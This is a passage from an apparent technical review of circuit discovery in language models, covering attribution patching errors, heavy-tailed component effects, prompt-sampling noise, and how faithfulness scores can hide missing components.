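| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| Recalling facts that the model itself knows | 36 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 circuits look far more concentrated, but "head" means something different in each column. In these Qwen2.5 models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so ablating one set disrupts all of those heads. The two families also differ in their training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only a comparison of matched models could isolate the effect of the attention mechanism.

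In both Qwen2.5 models in the table, the decisive head is in the first layer for both IOI and factual recall. That head may supply something that nearly every task needs, in which case we can learn little about either circuit from its large effect. The counts come from cumulative ablations, so they reflect interactions between heads as well as each head's separate effect.

### How component size, sign and averaging change the curve

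Rios-Sialer and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effects of small components in Qwen3-4B, and also patched whole attention layers and whole MLP blocks on 71 prompt pairs. Four of these large components accounted for most of the effect, and layer 24's attention had the largest. The model's handling of the same topic therefore looks diffuse across small components and concentrated across large ones, although the two experiments also differed in their prompts and methods. Even among the large components, the effects are not obviously heavy-tailed. The fifth-largest effect was about half the largest, which on an exact power-law curve corresponds to a tail index of about 2.3.

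Merging small components into large ones can make a curve steeper or flatter, because parts that push the behaviour in the same direction add up and parts that oppose each other cancel. If the parts were independent draws from one power law, the merged effects would keep the same tail index, because a large sum of such draws usually comes from a single large term. A researcher who suspects a power law could fit the tail for neurons and again for groups of neurons. If the two indices differ widely, the neuron effects are not independent, do not follow one power law, or both.

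The distribution of effects also depends on which components are ranked together. Rios-Sialer and colleagues included residual stream states, whose scores were about ten times as large as those of attention layers and MLP blocks. Each state contains everything that earlier layers have written to the stream, so ranking these states alongside the layers counts the same contributions several times and fills the top ranks with residual stream states.

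Pooling layers can create a heavy tail that no single layer has. If the effects within each layer are exponentially distributed, and the rates vary across layers according to a gamma distribution, the pooled effects have an exact power-law tail. Shan and Mueller found a contrast between layer 0 and the other layers, which makes this kind of mixture a realistic possibility.

The direction of patching changed the shape of the Qwen3-4B scores. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated the effect of writing clean activations into the reference run, the scores had a long positive tail that reached about 1.2. In the opposite direction, the scores were roughly symmetric and stayed within about 0.04 of zero. However, their plots leave out the top and bottom 1% of scores, which matter most for the tail.

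The treatment of signs has a similar influence. Kramár and colleagues define a cancellation ratio for each component:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects over prompt pairs| / (sum of absolute effects over prompt pairs)

A component's cancellation ratio is one minus the size of its average effect divided by its average absolute effect. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. A component with an effect of +2 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half has an average effect of 0.5 and an average absolute effect of 1.5, so its ratio is about 0.67. If every component had the same ratio below 1, dropping the signs before averaging would multiply every point on the rank-size curve by the same factor. Because the ratio can vary between components, dropping the signs can change both the order of the components and the steepness of the curve.

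Averaging over prompts also lowers the rank of components that respond to a single name, and more names lower it further. The IOI set of Kramár and colleagues has six names, so averaging cuts the effect of a component that works for only one answer to a sixth. With a hundred names, it would be cut to a hundredth. The choice of facts also mattered in Venkatesh's experiment, where Pythia 6.9B lost 80% of its accuracy after 4 ablations on the 357 facts it knew, but only after 93 ablations on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew. A tail index therefore depends on the components, the measure and the prompts as well as the model.

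### What a test of the tail requires

The standard procedure for testing a power law comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who set it out in 2009 in a paper on power laws in empirical data. It begins with a cutoff x_min, above which the power law is supposed to hold. For the k effects above the cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail index is

α ≈ k / (ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(x_k/x_min))

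with a standard error of about α/√k. The procedure picks the cutoff that brings the fitted law closest to the data above it. The researcher then simulates many data sets from the fitted law, fits each of them in the same way, and checks how often their distance from the fit is as large as the real one. If that happens only rarely, the power law is a poor description.

Even if a power law fits the data well, another distribution may fit as well or better. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman therefore compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with its likelihood under alternatives, including the exponential, the log-normal and a power law with an exponential cutoff. The power law with a cutoff is especially relevant to networks, because their component effects must have a cutoff somewhere.

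With few large effects, these comparisons have little power. If 20 effects lie above the cutoff, the standard error of the tail index is 22% of the estimate, so an estimate of 1 is compatible with both a finite and an infinite mean. Even 100 effects may not be enough to rule out a log-normal. Suppose 10,000 effects are log-normal with σ = 3, and someone fits a power law to the largest 100. The estimated tail index will be close to 1, with a standard error of 0.1. The local steepness of the true tail rises only from about 0.9 at the 100th-largest effect to about 1.3 at the largest, and a sample of 100 would usually be too small to detect this change.

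A test on a neural network should also use exact effects, since errors in attribution patching are likely to distort the top of the ranking. The effects should come from all components of one kind or from a random sample of them, because a list that a search has already filtered by size lacks an unknown part of the distribution. The same head at neighbouring token positions is unlikely to give independent values, so the data contain less information than the same number of independent values would. Because measurement noise also affects the fit, the researcher should repeat it on separate sets of prompts.

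None of the researchers discussed here reports such a test. Their results support the weak version of the premise, that a few components often have much larger effects than the typical one. The clearest evidence is the exhaustive head ablations in Llama 3 8B. The results overall do not establish a power law, let alone a tail index below 1, at which a single component can account for much of the total. The most complete set of published counts, from Geneformer, has a tail lighter than an exponential. However, the results do not rule out a heavy tail for any of the behaviours studied. Someone who needs an upper limit on missed effects therefore cannot take a tail index from this literature or assume a light tail.

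## Circuit discovery as a biased sample of components

The published measurements don't provide a tail index to use, so a researcher may try to infer the effects of unexamined components from those already examined. That inference depends on how the search selected the examined components. A search that has examined 100 of 10,000 components could have chosen them in four ways.

| How the search chose the 100 | What follows about the other 9,900 |
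|---|---|
| The largest true effects | None has a larger effect than the smallest of the 100 |
| The largest estimated effects | None has a larger estimate, but any of them could have a larger true effect |
| A uniform random draw | Most probably resemble the sample, but a few could have far larger effects |
| The easiest to interpret | Nothing, unless we know how interpretability relates to effect size |

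If the smallest effect among the true top 100 of 10,000 components is 0.01, each of the 9,900 missed components has an effect of at most 0.01, and their total effect is at most 99. But finding the true top 100 requires measuring all 10,000 components, and anyone who has done that can add up the missed effects directly.

Even the true top 100 components are not representative of all 10,000. If effects fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the median effect is about 0.02 among the top 100 and about 0.0002 among all 10,000. Multiplying the average effect of the top 100 by 10,000 would estimate the total effect at 519, when the real total is 9.8. A random draw of 100 components avoids this bias, but it will almost certainly miss the largest component.

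Most circuit searches keep the largest estimated effects. Let t be the smallest absolute estimate among the chosen components. Every other component has an absolute estimate of at most t, so its true effect satisfies

|I(n)| ≤ t + |error in the estimate for n|

The limit on the largest missed effect therefore depends on the errors in the estimates for components that nobody checked. Researchers often measure the chosen components exactly, which reveals the errors in those estimates, but the errors for the other components may not be similar.

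Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this assumption on MLP neurons in three models, with three tasks each. They measured the exact effects of the neurons with the largest estimates, then shifted all the other estimates by the median error. The shift made those estimates worse in eight of the nine cases. On two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, it raised the average error by 80% and 93%. When they instead took the median error from a small sample spread evenly over the whole ranking, the average error on the Gemma tasks fell by 17–26%.

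Such a correction improves the typical estimate, but a median is insensitive to the few largest errors, which determine the largest missed effect. In the GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. However, in the Gemma experiments, exactly measuring the effects of the components with the largest estimates was enough to find nearly all of the ten largest effects, so missing one of the very largest effects may be rare on tasks like these.

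### Why attribution patching misses large effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching can badly underestimate an effect. One occurs when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Attention is saturated when one weight is close to 1. A small change in that weight's score then hardly changes the weight, so the gradient is close to zero.

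Suppose a head gives one position an attention weight of 0.999 on the clean prompt, and replacing that position's key with the reference key lowers its attention score by 10. The weight then falls to 0.04. The gradient on the clean prompt is about 0.001 per unit of score, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.01, which is almost a hundred times too small.

To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

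estimated I(n) = Σ (patched weight − clean weight) · ∂L/∂(weight)

The sum includes all the attention weights that the patched query or key affects. In the example, the formula uses the true fall of 0.96. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia 12B, on the prompt about Barcelona and Spain, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

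The other situation is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. The component's output reaches the logits directly through the residual stream, and indirectly through later layers that take it as input. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in one can bring the estimate close to zero. Suppose the direct effect is −2.0 and the indirect effect is +1.8, so the true effect is −0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is −0.02, a tenth of the true effect. With an 11% error, it is −0.002, a hundredth of the true effect.

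The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is −2.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives −0.02. The absolute values sum to 2.2, and dividing by 11 gives 0.2. This matches the true size only by coincidence, but GradDrop only needs to move the component far enough up the ranking for someone to measure it exactly.

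The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is incomplete. Kramár and colleagues examined the three most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected among neurons. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so either several indirect effects cancelled each other or the error had another cause. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Even both fixes together cannot guarantee that there are no false negatives, so Kramár and colleagues also propose random tests of the remaining components.

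### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from the curvature of the whole network downstream of the patched component. They found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. They conclude that earlier fixes, including those of Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete, but they did not include the Kramár fixes in their experimental comparison.

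Their own correction adds a second-order term. Let δ be the change in the component's activation, n(r) − n(x), and H the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to that activation. Then

true effect = estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A score of 1 means the second-order term is as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang treat estimates with a score above 0.3 as suspect.

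Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11), which is part of the IOI circuit. On 50 IOI prompts, the head's true effect was 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174, which ranked 27th. The reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

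A search that kept the top 26 heads by attribution patching, the number of heads in the IOI circuit, would have narrowly missed L4H11. It would have included the other 25 of the true top 26, an overlap of 96%. An overlap score counts every component equally, so missing the 7th-largest effect lowers the score by the same amount as missing the 26th-largest.

The score is a limited safeguard. In a test on Pythia 410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Measuring 40% of the neurons exactly would be infeasible in a model with billions of them. Computing the score can also take more work than measuring a component directly. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the second-order correction, whereas measuring the head takes one forward pass.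 The correction saves time only when one calculation covers many components. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, it took 5.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 for attribution patching alone.

A high score shows that an estimate is unreliable, but the corrected value may still be far from the truth. If the rest of the network is linear, the saturated head in the earlier example has a score of about 5, which is above the threshold. But the correction would raise the predicted fall in attention only from 0.01 to 0.06, when the true fall is 0.96. On IOI in Pythia 410M, the correction even raised the error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%, because the patched activations were too far from the originals for a second-order approximation. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

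Zhang and Wang also derive a bound on the remainder, which could in principle provide the limit on errors that the search lacks. The bound depends on how fast the second derivatives change between the two activations. They estimated this rate from three points, and the resulting bound held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A limit on the largest missed effect requires a bound that holds for every component left out, and at a 5% failure rate the bound would fail for 500 of 10,000 components.

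### Choosing components because they are interpretable

Researchers sometimes study the components whose role they can already name. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced 30 features in each of four Geneformer layers, selecting features for their good annotations. A feature has an annotation if the genes most closely associated with it match a known biological process or pathway. Kendiukhov later traced every active feature in layer 5, one of those four layers.

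In the exhaustive tracing, eight of the 20 layer-5 features with the most edges had no annotation, so selecting features by annotation could not have included them. Kendiukhov describes this as a systematic bias. But 46% of all the traced features had no annotation, so unannotated features were slightly less common in the top 20 (40%) than overall. Judging by edge counts, annotation is a poor predictor of importance. The selective tracing would probably have missed most of the top 20 anyway, because it covered only 30 of the 4,065 features, less than 1%.

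We know this only because someone traced all the features. Someone who saw only the selected 30 could not have told whether annotated features had more or fewer edges than the others, or about the same number.

The two tracings differ in too many ways to compare their mean numbers of edges per feature. The later paper gives means of 1,737 for the selective tracing and 343 for the exhaustive one. The selective tracing used 200 cells and, for layer 5, measured responses in 12 later layers, while the exhaustive one used 20 cells and three later layers. The 1,737 was also calculated by dividing 52,116 edges by 30 features, although those edges came from 120 features in four layers. The 27-fold increase in edges is therefore a comparison between 120 features and 4,065, rather than between 30 and 4,065.

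The gap nearly disappears if we compare only the layers that both tracings measured. The selected layer-5 features had on average 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17, against about 171 and 63 for all features. Even these figures are only roughly comparable, because measurements from 20 cells are noisier, and noise can move weak connections above or below the threshold.

### Noise from the choice of prompts

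Each component's average effect also depends on which prompts are sampled, so a different sample can rank the components differently. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The coefficient of variation across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) was often close to 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for attribution patching.

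With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a ratio of 0.5 means an uncertainty of about 5%, and a ratio of 1 means about 10%. Errors of this size would rarely move a component from 7th place to 27th, but they are enough to reorder components near the cutoff, where neighbours in the ranking have almost equal effects.

The discovered circuits varied a good deal. Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, each drawn with replacement from the original set. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72.

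The average index was higher for new prompts from the same generators (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799) than for bootstrap resampling. It is unclear why resampling should change the circuits more than new prompts do, since averages over sets of the same size should vary by about the same amount in both cases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an index of at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling to be called stable.

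A circuit can miss little even when the index is low. If effects fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on among 10,000 components, those ranked 73rd to 100th account for only 3.3% of the total effect, while the largest accounts for 10.2%. Two circuits can therefore disagree on 28 of their 100 edges and still differ little in total missed effect, if the disagreements are near the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index weights all edges equally and may hide a stable core.

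The settings of the discovery method also affect which components it finds. For a task about completing a range of years, Méloux and colleagues extracted a circuit of 10 edges and another of 28 from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by changing how they combined scores and replaced activations. The circuits shared only three edges but disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

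*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varied only the thresholds for pruning a graph of estimated effects. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, although Parekh deliberately chose thresholds that would give different circuits. Parekh proposes keeping only the edges that remain at every setting. This removes edges that depend on a particular threshold, but it cannot restore a component that the estimates rank too low, because every setting uses the same estimates.

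### Where averages and bootstrap intervals mislead

The effects of a single component can be heavy-tailed across prompts, whether or not average effects are heavy-tailed across components. As an extreme case, suppose a component changes the logit difference by 3 on one prompt in 500 and does nothing on the others, so its average effect is 0.006. A random sample of 100 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of the prompts on which the component has an effect. The estimated average is then 0, and the bootstrap 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, because resampling can only repeat prompts already in the sample. If the sample contains one prompt on which the component has an effect, the estimated average is 0.03, five times the true value.

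With a less extreme heavy tail, the problem is similar but harder to notice. Most samples lack the largest values, so they understate the spread and the bootstrap interval is usually too narrow. If the variance were infinite, the ordinary bootstrap interval for an average would stay unreliable no matter how many prompts we used. Changes in logits are bounded in practice, so a large enough sample would work, but it might need far more than the 50 prompts used for L4H11.

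Bootstrap intervals also don't account for the errors of attribution patching itself. More prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval for L4H11 around a value near 0.174, but the true effect would still be near 0.765.

One published interval has a more basic problem. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry in a circuit-discovery competition, use the bootstrap to remove edges whose scores are unstable. Unstable scores are common: in GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges with a non-zero average score changed sign across ten samples. For each edge, they compute the score on each of ten resamples, take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those ten scores, and use the interval

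μ ± 1.96 · σ/√10

σ is already an estimate of the standard error, since it measures how much the average score varies from one resample to the next. The usual 95% interval is μ ± 1.96 · σ. Dividing σ by √10 measures how precisely ten resamples determine μ, not how well the original prompts represent the task. An interval computed this way shrinks towards zero width as the number of resamples grows, even with no new prompts.

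If the averages are roughly normal, this nominal 95% interval contains the true average score about 53% of the time with 5 resamples, 43% with 10 and 37% with 15, the three numbers Nikankin and colleagues tried. With 1,000 resamples, that would fall to about 5%. With ten resamples and the standard way of assembling a circuit, the filter still improved the circuits' performance score on all six combinations of model and task in the validation data. But the number of resamples, which should affect only the precision of the calculation, also determines how many unstable edges pass the filter.

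## What a faithfulness score reveals about missing components

Researchers usually test a discovered circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. This measure, called the circuit's faithfulness, is often the only published number that depends on the unexamined components.

### The normalised score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the following formula:

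f(C) = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

L(M) is the full model's average on the behaviour measure, L(C) is the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and L(∅) is the average with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model on average. The joint missed effect I(U) is L(C) − L(M), so the formula can also be written as

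f(C) = 1 + I(U) / (L(M) − L(∅))

Faithfulness is therefore the joint missed effect on a different scale.

The score exceeds 1 if the missing components suppress the behaviour on balance, as the Negative Name Movers do in IOI. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 1.486 for IOI circuits found by Edge Pruning. The score falls below 0 if the circuit alone does worse than the fully ablated model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured a score of −0.17 for an addition circuit tested on an unrelated task.

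A common threshold for calling a circuit faithful is 85%. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) sets it as the target for circuits with 1–2% of a model's edges, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) applies it to circuits for refusal and sycophancy.

The same faithfulness percentage can correspond to different amounts of missing behaviour because the fully ablated score, L(∅), varies. If the reference prompts have a different correct answer, replacing every activation gives that answer the higher logit, so L(∅) is negative. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit scores 3.0, a shortfall of 1.0 logit. Faithfulness is 75% if the fully ablated model scores 0, but 87.5% if it scores −4.0.

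### One score, three sets of missing components

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.8 and the fully ablated model 0. Faithfulness is 95%, and the joint missed effect is −0.2. If effects are additive, any of these sets of missing components would give that result:

| Missing components | Largest missed effect | Total missed effect | Joint missed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with an effect of −0.0002 each | 0.0002 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
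| One with an effect of −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One with −1.0 and one with +0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The largest missed effect in the last row is 5,000 times that in the first, so a circuit that is 95% faithful can lack a component that accounts for a quarter of the model's logit difference. Missed effects of −10.2 and +10 would also give the same score, so the score alone does not limit the size of the largest missed effect or the total size of all missed effects.

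If every missing component supported the behaviour, a faithfulness shortfall of 0.2 would mean that the missing effects totalled 0.2 and that no single effect exceeded that. But real models also contain components that suppress the behaviour, as the head ablations in Llama 3 8B showed. Small effects can cancel too. If 10,000 missing components each had an effect of 0.002 in a random direction, their joint effect would typically be about 0.2, but the sizes of their individual effects would add up to 20.

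Cancellation also means that adding an important component can make the faithfulness score worse. Adding the component with the effect of −1.0 to the circuit in the last row raises the circuit's score to 4.8 and its faithfulness to 120%. Adding the other component instead lowers faithfulness to 75%. Either addition reduces the total missed effect but moves faithfulness further from 100%. A search that adds one component at a time and keeps only additions that improve faithfulness would stop at 95%.

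In a post on circuit evaluation metrics, Niels and Iván give a minimal example in which one node does the whole task, a second always outputs +1, and a third always outputs −1. A circuit containing the first node is perfectly faithful if it includes both of the other nodes or neither, but it scores 0 if it includes only one of them.

### What joint ablation detects

The strongest argument for faithfulness is that it measures the joint effect of the missing components directly, without assuming additivity. The four interchangeable components in the earlier example seem unimportant when measured one at a time, but the circuit without them keeps only 1.0 of the 4.0 logits. Its faithfulness is therefore 25% (taking the fully ablated score as 0), which shows that something important is missing.

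The faithfulness test takes little compute whether the circuit leaves out 100 heads or a billion neurons, and it doesn't depend on gradient estimates for those components. A low score is therefore good evidence that the circuit lacks something the behaviour needs under that ablation. If effects are additive, the score gives a lower bound on the total missed effect.

Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the model. They compared ordinary attribution patching on edges with a version that averages the gradient over several points between the reference and clean inputs. Both methods found circuits that shared many nodes with reference circuits, but the second method's circuits were more faithful. They conclude that measuring overlap with a known circuit cannot replace testing faithfulness, which makes sense if a few missing edges can matter far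 more than the rest.

A faithful circuit only has to produce the behaviour when it runs alone. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that other components may take over when the circuit is removed from the intact model, which is a question of completeness.

### How a heavy tail changes the curve

Researchers often add components in ranked order and plot faithfulness against circuit size. If all effects are additive and support the behaviour, the score of the top k components is their share of the total effect. The first three rows of this table apply that to the power-law curves for 10,000 components from the earlier example. The last row shows what happens if the search ranks the third-largest component last.

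| Tail index α | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 9.4% | 31.1% |
| 1 | 29.9% | 53.0% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.5, third-largest component ranked last | 88.0% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

With the heaviest tail, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, and it looks much the same when the third-largest component is missing. In that case, the missing component has a larger effect than all the components from the tenth-largest down combined. Yet the score passes 85% within ten components and levels off at 93%, so a researcher might reasonably think the circuit is complete and stop there.

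On the flat part of the curve, going from 100 to 1,000 components raised the score by 0.54 percentage points. If the ranking were correct, each of the remaining 9,000 components would have a smaller effect than any of those 900, so together they could add at most 5.4 points. The gap to 100% is 6.8 points, so either the search ranked something too low or the effects are not additive. This check fails if the search also missed a suppressing component of similar size, because the curve then levels off near 100%.

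Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a fast rise of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. On average over four subject–verb agreement tasks, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. Two hundred equally strong neurons would also give a perfect score at that size, but the curve would rise in a straight line instead of bending.

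### The area scores of the MIB benchmark

To compare discovery methods without choosing one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues summarise the whole curve in two numbers. With k as the proportion of the model's edges in the circuit C_k, these are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A faithfulness score above 1 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

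Both areas are approximated from ten circuit sizes, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The four sizes up to 1% get 1.4% of the weight, while the three largest (20%, 50% and 100%) get 85%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% on would have a CMD of 0.014, which is close to perfect. Random circuits score about 0.7. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence about the small circuits that people try to interpret.

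Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this weighting can reverse a comparison between rankings. On a subject–verb agreement task in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward. With another, faithfulness stayed at zero up to about 1% of the components and then overshot. The second ranking scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and slightly better on CMD. The first scored higher (0.76 to 0.59) on their own measure, which averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale and caps faithfulness at 1. A logarithmic scale suits heavy-tailed effects better because most of the change happens at small sizes, but the cap hides any overshoot that could reveal missing suppressors.

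*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for a different reason. CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong suppressing components, because including them in the circuit lowers faithfulness. In the worked example, adding the component with an effect of +0.8 lowered the score from 95% to 75%, although CMD still measures the imbalance correctly.

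Exact measurements of single edges do not guarantee a low CMD either. On IOI in Qwen2.5 0.5B, ranking edges by exact effects gave a CMD of 0.49, while Hanna and colleagues' gradient method gave 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations: they used fewer prompts for the exact measurements, and the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

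### The choice of ablation

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher does the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved, including what to ablate (heads or edges), what to replace it with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues' main test case was the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87% after replacing whole heads with average activations at particular token positions. The circuit is defined by its edges as well as its heads, but ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that such a test can inflate the score, since the circuit can use connections that the search never identified. But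 for IOI, the median score rose well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions instead. Scores fell when they used activations from other prompts in place of averages or ablated at every token position, and some combinations gave scores below 0%.

Zhang and colleagues later retested the same 26 heads with three kinds of replacement. Faithfulness was 0.956 with averages, 0.906 with constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's, and 0.644 with activations from other prompts. The missing share of the behaviour therefore ranged from 4% to 36%, depending on the replacement. The circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors in the test with the highest faithfulness, but 40.6% in the test with the lowest.

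No single way of ablating a component is correct for every purpose. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zero has a substantial effect because it destroys information the program needs. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether we count keeping track of positions as part of the task. Any limit on missed effects therefore holds only for the ablation used to measure them.

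### Misranking circuits of the same size

Even with the ablation fixed, the more faithful of two circuits can be the worse match to the model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's own answer, right or wrong, except in a task about comparing years, where they checked whether the answer was valid. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second set.

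Ranking circuits by faithfulness put 13.2–24.4% of pairs in the wrong order when the ablation used activations from other prompts. Four automated methods had found these circuits in pretrained language models. Random ranking would get about half the pairs wrong, so the score is informative but not very reliable for choosing between similar circuits.

These mistakes usually led to only a small loss of agreement, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points depending on the method. One point corresponds to a single prompt in a test set of 100, so sampling noise probably explains some of the misrankings. Geng and colleagues also made circuits for the year-comparison task by swapping components in and out of a published circuit. Under zero ablation, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of those pairs, and the average loss was much larger, at 25.5 points.

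They attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The components in the circuit still run normally, but some of their inputs now come from replaced activations, and a circuit may score well because it works well on these unusual inputs. They tested this on 100 persistent misrankings by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. They made up to 50 attempts per case, so a few of these reversals may be due to chance.

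A small part of what two circuits leave out can determine which of them scores higher. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the missing inputs to a single component, was enough.

### Averages over prompts

Faithfulness is normally a ratio of averages, so a circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can still score close to 1. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores on individual prompts had an interquartile range of up to 50% and outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

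The outliers are less alarming than they look, because a tiny denominator can make a ratio huge. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%. Small denominators also distort averages of such ratios. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two ratios gives 138%. Differences in logits on each prompt are a safer guide to missed effects than percentages.

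uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They tested three published circuits: the IOI circuit, one that completes a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), and one that fills in the next argument name in a Python docstring. For each, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 reference prompts and computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. It is 0 if the two are identical.

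| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit did worst on prompts with romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases had the same reference prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The greater-than circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

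The high mean KL divergences do not contradict the 87% for IOI, because that figure is based on the logit difference between two names, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. The test was also harsher than the original, since the reference prompt could differ in object and place as well as names.

These divergences don't have an especially heavy tail. The worst IOI case is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution would typically be about 4.9 above it. But the million combinations came from only 2,000 prompts, and the IOI prompts used only eight objects, so the test could easily have missed rarer failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to set an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, but that doesn't limit the divergence on the worst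 1% of inputs.

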